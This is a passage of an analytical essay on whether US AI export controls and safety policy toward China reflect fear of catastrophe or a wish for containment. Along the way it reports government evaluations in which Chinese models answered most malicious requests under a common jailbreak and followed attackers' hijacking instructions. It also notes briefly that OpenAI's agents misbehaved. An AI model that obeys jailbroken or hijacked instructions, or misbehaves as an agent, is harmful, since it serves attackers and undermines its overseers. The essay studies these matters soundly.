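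Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions. Sales to China could not reduce the supply for American customers or exceed half of what Nvidia sold to those customers. Buyers had to screen for compliance, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

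None of these conditions covers what a buyer might train. An official who feared that a Chinese laboratory would lose control of a model, or release one that could help make a bioweapon, could have required buyers to test their models for those dangers. Chinese companies might have refused, but the requirement would at least have been related to the risk.

Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. If Tencent had received 150,000 H200s, put them all in one cluster and matched DeepSeek's efficiency, it could have performed 10^26 operations in about 23 days. A real cluster of that size would probably be less efficient, but even at half the speed it would have taken less than seven weeks.

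These approvals are hard to reconcile with either strict containment or a strict fear of catastrophe. Someone determined to hold China back, or who thought a very large model might kill people, would not offer Tencent enough chips to train one. Money explains part of the policy. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25. If they were all H200s and the duty applied to the full price, the government earned about $600 million.

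A milder form of containment may explain the rest. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that US officials seem to have concluded that selling older chips could slow China's effort to make its own, while the US kept the newest ones. If so, the aim was to keep Chinese companies dependent and a generation behind. Chinese officials appear to have seen the same possibility, since they encouraged companies to use domestic chips and left around 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but didn't explain why.

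Some controls have also been open to negotiation. In September 2025 the department extended its blacklist to companies that were at least half owned by blacklisted ones, which closed an obvious loophole. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the extension until November 10, 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The suspension does badly on the exit test, because the loophole was as dangerous after the talks as before. It doesn't prove that officials invented the danger, since governments do trade real security for other things.

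### Distillation and the September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The agencies said the practice had begun by late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, developers sent requests through several routes to hide their origin and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

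The advisory only recommends defences. American officials had threatened to go further in July, when some of them reportedly wanted to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies over distillation. China's Commerce Ministry responded to those reports by complaining of "AI hegemony", according to Cumhuriyet's *Çin'den ABD'ye yapay zeka şirketlerine yaptırım tehdidini durdurma çağrısı*.

The ministry replied to the advisory on September 9. It said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and that Washington called the practice an attack only when Chinese companies did it. It accused the security agencies of intervening in ordinary commerce to benefit private companies, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext. The translated reply also contains the remark about technological hegemony that Stan took for a response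 to Amodei's essay. The ministry published the reply three days before the essay, so Stan probably connected the remark to the wrong event.

The charge of a double standard has some merit, but copying an open model whose licence allows it is different from using disguised accounts to copy a closed one. However, the advisory's complaint that the companies broke terms of use is about property, and would be the same if the models were harmless.

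There is a better safety argument for stopping distillation. A company that copies a model's skill at finding software flaws doesn't automatically copy the filters the model's maker placed around it, and if the company then publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Restrictions based on this argument would cover any developer who distilled dangerous abilities, as the clause that New York dropped from the RAISE Act might have done, but the advisory concerns only companies in China. The defences it describes could still reduce misuse, because a developer that learns to detect disguised accounts can use the same methods against criminals.

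On the day of the advisory, Bessent said that because Chinese companies distilled American models, "they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, distillation can shrink the American lead but not end it. That would do little to reassure someone worried about misuse, since a model a few months behind the frontier can still help an attacker.

### Chinese customers and Chinese models

Anthropic had long refused to offer its models in China. In September 2025 it also excluded companies anywhere that were more than 50% owned by companies based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. It said Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could build tools for the Chinese military or use distillation to compete with American developers. The concern about distillation is partly commercial.

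An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy of excluding Chinese-owned companies would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when its sales were running at about $5 billion a year. That is a real sacrifice, but it also helps America stay ahead. Ownership is also a poor guide to which customers are dangerous, since the policy excludes a Chinese-owned furniture exporter in Singapore but does nothing to stop an American who plans to release a virus. The policy works better against distillation, because Chinese developers could otherwise open accounts through foreign subsidiaries.

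Existing bans on Chinese models are narrow. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, mainly to protect data. Such bans can keep an official's files off a Chinese server, but they can't stop an attacker from downloading a model's weights. Even a nationwide ban would be hard to enforce against an attacker. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their security risks would serve American interests.

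In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised both security and commercial concerns. It warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, which would matter if they ran a power company's software. It also complained that the United States had no open-weight model as good at a similar price, and its first group of recommendations was to "Build the American Alternative". It compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, a precedent that is more about dependence on China than about mass harm. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and then had to remove it at public expense.

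The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese AI model release. The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* (2026) translated the think tank's report and told readers that its "security threats" served to lobby the American state to suppress China. But the report also contains evidence of a danger unrelated to rivalry, since DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%. The journal's suspicion is easier to justify for the proposed rule than for this evidence, because the rule would require rapid assessments only for Chinese models.

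### How the government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, evaluates these models for the federal government. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute, and officials recently renamed it again to include the words "Super Intelligence". Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China.

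| Chinese model and date of report | What CAISI measured | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Ability, cost, security, political narratives, adoption | Behind US models on almost every test and much easier to misuse |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Ability, censorship, adoption | Best Chinese model at its release; matched about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
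| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Ability and cost | About eight months behind; cheaper than a similar US model on five of seven tests |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Ability, cyber skills, security, safeguards | Resisted every public hijacking attack; never refused to develop software exploits |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Cyber skills | Well behind the best US models but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The first report came with a political message from Lutnick, who declares in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements are more useful. With a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also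 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions, such as sending phishing emails.

CAISI has also published results that are unfavourable to American companies. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro up to 53% cheaper than the comparable American model, although it was 41% more expensive on one test. A centre that only wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models would have had reason to leave out the savings.

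The tests have become more relevant to catastrophic risk over time. A model's download count and how often it repeats Party narratives are weak evidence of whether it could cause mass harm, and the two reports of July 2026 cover neither. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. British testers worked on the Kimi K3 report, so a purely American motive is less likely there.

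But CAISI did not test the safeguards under the same conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, while it used the American models through the companies' services, with their additional filters switched on. This reflects how an attacker would access each product. However, the comparison can't separate Chinese carelessness from the effects of publishing a model's weights, because anyone who runs an American open-weight model themselves can also avoid the maker's filters.

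By CAISI's own measures, the models that could do the most damage in cyberattacks are American. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in 41 tasks. The best models achieved it in about 20, with their outer safeguards disabled for the test. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts, against a target with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Once its weights are public, attackers can use it without anyone's permission, which is a reason to test it even though American models are stronger.

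American models face many of the same tests and appear in CAISI's reports on Chinese models for comparison, but they don't get the same publicity. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models with their safeguards removed, but gave no results. Among the releases that NIST lists up to June 2026, the separate reports on American models are early joint tests with Britain, from before CAISI changed its name in 2025. The later reports on individual developers' models are about Chinese ones.

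*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June Trump asked American developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, and ordered a classified system for assessing them. This lets American companies correct faults before the public hears of them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a weakness helps attackers and developers might stop volunteering. Publishing weaknesses in Chinese models also helps attackers, and many American businesses use those models. It would help to know whether CAISI warned Z.ai and Moonshot before it published its findings, because a safety agency would want them to fix their models, while an agency that mainly wanted to protect American sales would gain more from the bad publicity.

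Some evaluation outside these reports is less selective. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and ran on about 30 frontier models. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use. Publishing such results for every model by name would pass the test of reach.

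### The pending bills and who pays

Congress is close to making the chip controls stricter. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills are likely to become law.

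The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, though Lau and colleagues had described a permanent ban days earlier. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the ban. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would have officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking tools to China and then impose American controls on the allies' companies.

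Of the three, the Chip Security Act is the easiest to connect with catastrophic risk, because governments can't enforce any limit on dangerous training if they don't know where the chips are. A treaty that bound American laboratories would need similar tracking inside the United States, but this bill tracks only exports. Warren, who supports all three, summarised the first two aims as not sending China chips or the equipment to make them, and neither aim depends on how dangerous a particular model is.

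The timing also suggests a motive other than preventing an AI accident. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) says momentum grew after reports that American intelligence had identified a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a Chinese spy, a claim Beijing denies. Her company was under investigation for chip smuggling. The scandal gave lawmakers good reason to worry about enforcement, but no new information about what Chinese models could do.

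These measures have cost American companies money, so the United States gives something up too. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the 2025 restrictions on the H20 led to a $5.5 billion charge, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Huang has estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach $50 billion. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

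The loss may be much smaller in practice. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. When chips are scarce, one that doesn't go to a Chinese company can go to an American laboratory, so the chipmaker may lose little and the laboratory gains computing power. That makes the lost sales even weaker evidence of a fear of catastrophe. Under the MATCH Act, much of the cost would fall on companies in allied countries, such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

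## Can someone who fears catastrophe consistently want to hold China back?

Someone who fears catastrophe can consistently want to hold China back if they think the United States can slow down safely only while it is ahead. They will support the same chip controls as someone who just wants America to win, so the tests of reach and reciprocity can't distinguish the two. But only the argument from fear requires somebody to use the lead to make AI safer.

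### The argument that a lead buys safety

Amodei set out the argument in an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025. It comes down to four premises:

1. If the US and China are level, neither can afford to slow down.
2. If the US has a lead, it can slow down and still be ahead.
3. Chip controls widen the American lead.
4. American developers will spend some of that lead on making their models safe.

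In his example, the United States is two years ahead and spends six months of that lead on safety. It could also stay ahead by accelerating, but then its developers would have less time to be careful, so he wanted to rely partly on slowing China down. He admitted the plan "may be futile".

Shortly before the interview, Amodei had defended the same controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* without mentioning safety. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If China got the chips, he argued, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and gain a commanding lead. If it didn't, the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". He added that everyone should share the benefits in science and medicine, and that he only wanted to keep authoritarian countries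 from military dominance.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) combines the two arguments. It warns that a close race would discourage safety work, and Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. But the paper also says such a lead would provide "critical breathing room for democracies to set the rules and norms", which explicitly states the rule-setting motive. It doesn't say how much of that time companies should devote to safety.

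Amodei and his company would therefore want the lead even if nobody could lose control of an AI model. Their support for chip controls is consistent with fear of that danger, but is hardly evidence that they fear it.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim that a close race leaves no room to slow down is partly true. Anthropic expects that in such a race companies would skip prudent tests and governments would hesitate to pass safety rules. When opponents of American safety laws argued that China would jump ahead, Amodei called this "absolutely correct". Yet California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws while Chinese models were probably less than a year behind. Those laws are mild, so they show only that a close race leaves room for minor precautions.

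A wider lead may also just move the pressure onto the country that is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played rival companies for about ten rounds and could develop their technology safely or unsafely. Falling behind drove players towards the unsafe choice. People playing a game are a poor guide to governments, but if Chinese laboratories respond in the same way, an American lead could make American models safer and Chinese ones more dangerous.

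Whether a lead gives the US enough time depends on its size. In Amodei's example the US uses a quarter of its lead, which is only six weeks to three months if the lead is the six to twelve months he estimated in November 2026. By then he had also written that an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. A two-year slowdown would use up even the largest lead that Anthropic hopes for. A lead can give the US time for careful testing, but a slowdown of that length would need China to slow down too. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wrote in September that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as The Korea Times reports.

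A lead over China also doesn't protect a cautious American company from its American competitors. Amodei answered in the ChinaTalk interview that one law can bind all the American companies, whereas the US and China are in "Hobbesian international anarchy". This part of the argument depends on a law that Congress hasn't yet passed.

The evidence that chip controls widen the lead is weaker than the evidence that they preserve it. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Comparing the two estimates gives no sign that the lead grew, though their methods differed. NDTV reports that China has "continuously narrowed the gap" despite the restrictions.

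Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and notes that Chinese executives themselves name the shortage of computing power as a main constraint. Without the controls, Chinese companies might well have caught up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable factor" in whether they catch up.

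Controls may also encourage China to build a better chip industry of its own. In the interview, Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he thought only the years up to 2030 mattered. Someone who shared his fears but expected slower progress in AI could reasonably oppose the controls.

### Has anyone spent the lead?

Anthropic has spent some time on safety that it could have used to get further ahead. It restricted Mythos for about four months and delayed training its next model by six weeks. The delay alone equals at most about a quarter of the American lead over China, the share in Amodei's example.

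But if Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google continue, the best American model stays about as far ahead of the best Chinese one as before. China catches up only if all the leading American companies slow down, and by early December 2026 they had not agreed to do so. OpenAI had also paused some work, but it did so after its own agents misbehaved.

The federal government, which runs the chip controls, has refused to slow down at all. The officials who widen the lead therefore don't intend to use it to slow down, and the executive who wants to use it that way can't do so alone. The fourth premise is false for the administration, on the evidence so far, and partly true for Anthropic.

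In 2025, Amodei could have replied that it was too early to slow down, and that the US should save its lead for when models were more dangerous. That reply became much harder to make after he wrote in September 2026 that companies must slow down now.

Outsiders could measure how much of any future lead over China goes to safety. Suppose tighter controls lengthened the lead from eight months to eighteen. If companies still spent the same number of weeks testing each model before using or selling it, they would have used the extra ten months to try to win the race rather than to improve safety.

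### The security dilemma

Chinese officials can read Amodei's essays, and if they believe that a short American lead could become permanent, they have reason to spend more, move faster and skip tests. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe, and the second state's response leaves both worse off.

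In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the US could lose an AI race, that the race could start a war, and that people could lose control of AI. War is a risk because states that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. AI makes this risk worse because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, and two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that Taiwan supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

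They also write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, American restrictions meant to help the US win that race could help create it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. That is some evidence against their view, although a company's ambition isn't a national programme.

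In a related argument, a Global Times editorial on Amodei's essay said that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. A Chinese critic can therefore cite safety to oppose the controls, as Amodei does to support them.

Defenders of the controls answer that China would race anyway. Anthropic notes that the Chinese government launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund years before the controls began. This is good evidence that Chinese leaders already wanted their own chip industry, but much weaker evidence that they wanted superintelligence or that the controls haven't made them want it more.

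The other answer is that a lead gives the US leverage. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends extending the lead to gain time and bargaining power, but it calls on the government to speed up work on ways to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other. That work would be useful mainly to someone who hopes to sign such an agreement.

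Leverage helps prevent a catastrophe only if the US is willing to give something up in return for limits. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the US to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. Anthropic's paper instead makes "creating and maintaining a lead" the objective.

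How people argue for export controls also matters. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about them but thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely. Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, though he admits it didn't cover leaders.

### A model of the race

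Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when two states would choose to pause. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for banning superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Pausing slows a state down but doesn't rule out winning. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both countries, while a state that wins after pausing keeps control. The choice depends on four quantities:

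- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** from 0, if the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **Cost of losing control (C):** how bad this would be, where a safe win is worth 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** how unsure the states are about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

The combinations lead to four outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the danger. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

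Take a case in which the winner takes everything (W = 1), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2). The leader is ahead by 0.2. If both states pause, the leader's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 88%

The laggard wins the other 12% of the time, so pausing is worth 0.12 to it. If it races while the leader pauses, it gains 0.15 on the leader, which shrinks the gap to 0.05 and raises its chance of winning to about 38%. Racing is then worth:

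0.38 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2) ≈ 0.21

The laggard therefore races. The leader does better by pausing no matter what the laggard does, so the outcome is Subversion. The table compares this case with two others calculated from the same formulas.

| Gap (Δ) | Cost of losing control (C) | Outcome | Chance that someone loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Trust | 0% if both pause, 15% if both race |
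| 0.2 | 2 | Subversion: only the laggard races | About 6% |
| 0.2 | 4 | Safe Harmony: both pause | 0% |

So restricting the laggard can make the world safer or more dangerous. If two equal states would otherwise have raced, a gap of 0.2 cuts the risk from 15% to 6%. If they would have trusted each other and paused, the same gap raises the risk from zero to 6%. Amodei is sceptical that China would cooperate, so he has reason to prefer the gap, while someone who thinks a treaty is achievable has reason to oppose it. They disagree about what China would do, but they may fear catastrophe equally.

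Raising the laggard's estimate of the danger works better in this case. If its estimate of C is 4, racing is worth only 0.09 to it, so it pauses. But this works only if the leader pauses too. If the leader keeps racing, the laggard's estimate of C would have to exceed 16 before pausing was the better choice. An American government that warned China about superintelligence while racing towards it would be unlikely to persuade Chinese leaders to stop, even if they believed the warning.

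Making defeat less painful would also help. With C still at 2, the laggard would pause if it expected to get about 35% of what the winner gets. Amodei's wish to share the benefits of AI could help if Chinese officials believed it, but his talk of a durable advantage gives them reason to expect the opposite.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C, and leave differences in belief for future work. They treat each country as one rational actor that knows the size of the gap and chooses once between two policies. The race ends when either state succeeds. They take the gap as given, so the model leaves out any Chinese reaction to American restrictions. The gap of 0.2 doesn't correspond to a number of months, so we can't look up the real US and China in the table.

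The paper's claim that governments increasingly fear losing control is less convincing than its mathematics. The claim relies partly on Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked.

### Proposals that would bind both countries

Some people with the same fear of losing control want to give up the American lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the US and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research towards superintelligence. Members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how data centres use them. The treaty could postpone superintelligence for decades.

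The treaty's drafters accept that it would cede America's technological lead, cost companies money, delay useful AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also see some risk that it would help authoritarian governments, but less than if AI development continued as it is. They don't expect countries to sign it soon, and suggest stages by which governments could work up to it.

They disagree with Amodei partly about how long it takes to make AI safe. A two-year lead is enough if the work takes six months, but if it takes decades, no lead that anyone expects would be long enough, and only an agreement with China would help. They also disagree with him about whether such an agreement could last. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a treaty might make things 10% safer, and that the US should "absolutely seize that 10%".

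The draft treaty passes the tests of reach and reciprocity because it would hold the US and China to the same limits and inspections. It is weaker evidence of willingness to make sacrifices, because the institute has no frontier model to give up. The same proposal from Anthropic or the White House would be much stronger evidence.

The draft still matters for the containment reading because its drafters fear the outcome Amodei fears, but would stop American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. A Chinese critic who treats every American warning as a bid for supremacy would have to explain why these Americans want to give it up.

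### What would still tell the motives apart?

Someone who fears losing control of AI will use a lead to slow down, while someone who only wants to win will use it to get further ahead. This test works best for a government or a group of companies that can slow all frontier AI development in America. To pass it, they must take more time as their lead grows.

Observers can also ask whether someone who supports the controls would trade them for limits that bind both countries and that inspectors can verify. Refusing such a deal would suggest that this person cares more about keeping the lead than about the danger of losing control of AI, though refusing a deal that nobody could verify would prove little. Even someone who refused a verifiable deal might fear losing control, but fear even more what the Chinese government would do with AI as good as America's.

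Amodei has come close to answering this question. In 2025 he said that only "really compelling evidence" of danger might get the United States and China to agree to a pause, and told people who wanted one to find that evidence. By September 2026 he had seen enough evidence to ask American companies to slow down, but he still wanted tighter chip controls. He may think that the evidence hasn't yet persuaded either government. He could make his position much clearer by saying which limits and inspections he would accept in return for loosening particular controls.

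The Trump administration has bargained over some controls in trade talks, but there is no public sign that it has offered to loosen any of them in return for a limit on dangerous AI.

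## Which Western groups does the containment reading merge, and where do they overlap?

Americans spent much of 2026 fighting one another over AI safety policy, though Chinese newspapers often attribute the West's policy to a single actor, Washington. One senator wants to ban superintelligence, a chipmaker wants to sell to Chinese companies, and a congressman wants to stop those sales, so they can't all be following the same plan.

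Two questions separate these groups fairly well: whether a group supports limits on American AI developers, and whether it supports restrictions on China. The table gives their positions in early December 2026.

| Group | Limits on American developers? | Restrictions on China? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigners who want a treaty, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Yes: would stop work towards superintelligence | Only limits that also bind the United States |
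| Safety groups that lobby Congress, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes: fought the moratorium on state AI laws | Yes: supports tighter chip controls |
| Anthropic | Mostly yes: backed SB 53 and wants a compulsory waiting period, but promoted a weak federal bill | Yes: wants a chip ban and refuses Chinese-owned customers |
| OpenAI | Mixed: wants federal rules, but opposed SB 1047 | Mixed: complains about Chinese distillation, but signed a letter defending open-weight models |
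| Nvidia | Mostly no: signed the voluntary accord, but helped stop a planned self-regulator | No: lobbied against limits on chip sales |
| Meta | Mostly no: same record as Nvidia, and refused the EU's code of practice | No, at least on models: signed the open-weight letter |
| Investors opposed to regulation, such as Andreessen Horowitz | No: fund a campaign against state laws | Unclear: cite the race with China, mainly to oppose American rules |
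| National-security hawks in Congress | Divided: their chip bills ask nothing of American developers, but some want compulsory testing | Yes: want to ban sales of the best chips |
| The White House | Mostly no: fights state laws and prefers a voluntary accord | Partly: bans the newest chips but licenses older ones |
| Sponsors of the state frontier laws | Yes: wrote the laws and want the companies to agree on a slower pace | No position: their laws apply to developers from any country |
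| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Yes: would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Conditionally: would use export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere |

Every combination of the two kinds of measure has supporters. Anthropic wants both, and so does the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who in 2025 proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models and a bill to cut American AI off from China. The state legislators have asked only for restraint by developers. In their latest request, nine days before Amodei's September essay, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. Their text, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, didn't mention China. Nvidia has mostly opposed both kinds of measure.

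The containment reading fits the hawks best, but they have had to fight the White House and the largest American chipmaker to get what they want.

### The fight over chips

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Brian Mast, wanted Congress to be able to block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap the president. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), the activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", and Mast replied that this was Nvidia's lobbying line.

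Each camp therefore accused the other of helping China. Both wanted to beat China but disagreed about whether selling it older chips would help them do so. Mast's stated concern was "the future of military warfare", which is a reason to restrict China but has little to do with an AI system escaping its makers' control.

Nvidia had already defeated a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese customers for scarce chips. Eastland reports that at a hearing in December, the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have made it US policy to deny licences for chips with a total processing power of 4,800 or more. The H200 has more than three times that. Officials would also have restricted weaker chips while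 American customers were waiting for them.

That last condition suggests a commercial aim, because a shortage in America does not affect what a Chinese laboratory might do with a chip. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips for their data centres, supported the bill.

The White House has not endorsed the three chip bills now attached to the defence bill, although The Korea Times reports that it added provisions on overseas data centres to one of them. When Huang resigned in November over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate him, according to Lau and colleagues. Huang was back after 11 days. An administration that cared only about containing China would probably have welcomed his resignation.

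### Two letters in July

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

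Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures by August 2. Nearly half of the early ones came from Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counts 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta in a copy of the list from the first day. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate that these signatories were about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

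The letter fits the containment reading badly because its signatories asked for tools that could slow their own employers, rather than for restrictions on China. They wanted an international effort, and some said explicitly that it should include China. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan before he joined OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer, wrote that China had shown a wish to cooperate on safety and that Americans should reciprocate.

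Still, signing took little commitment. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down now, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Some of the signatories also want China to stay behind. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. Amodei signed, and so did Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI while the administration was expanding the chip controls. So a signature is evidence that someone fears losing control of AI, but not that they oppose containing China.

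Four days before the employees' letter, more than 50 companies, including Nvidia and Meta, published a statement defending open-weight models as essential to American leadership in AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The statement seemed to respond to officials' worries about Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asks whether the companies meant it. Nvidia, at least, has an obvious interest in open-weight models, since anyone who runs one needs chips.

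So the companies that appealed to American leadership were arguing against restrictions, while the employees who wanted a way to slow down did not mention beating China. If talk of safety were a cover for national ambition, we would expect roughly the opposite. OpenAI supported both letters, which is consistent because a company can favour open models today and want the option of a slowdown later. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June OpenAI had called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

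### Sanders's panel and his bill

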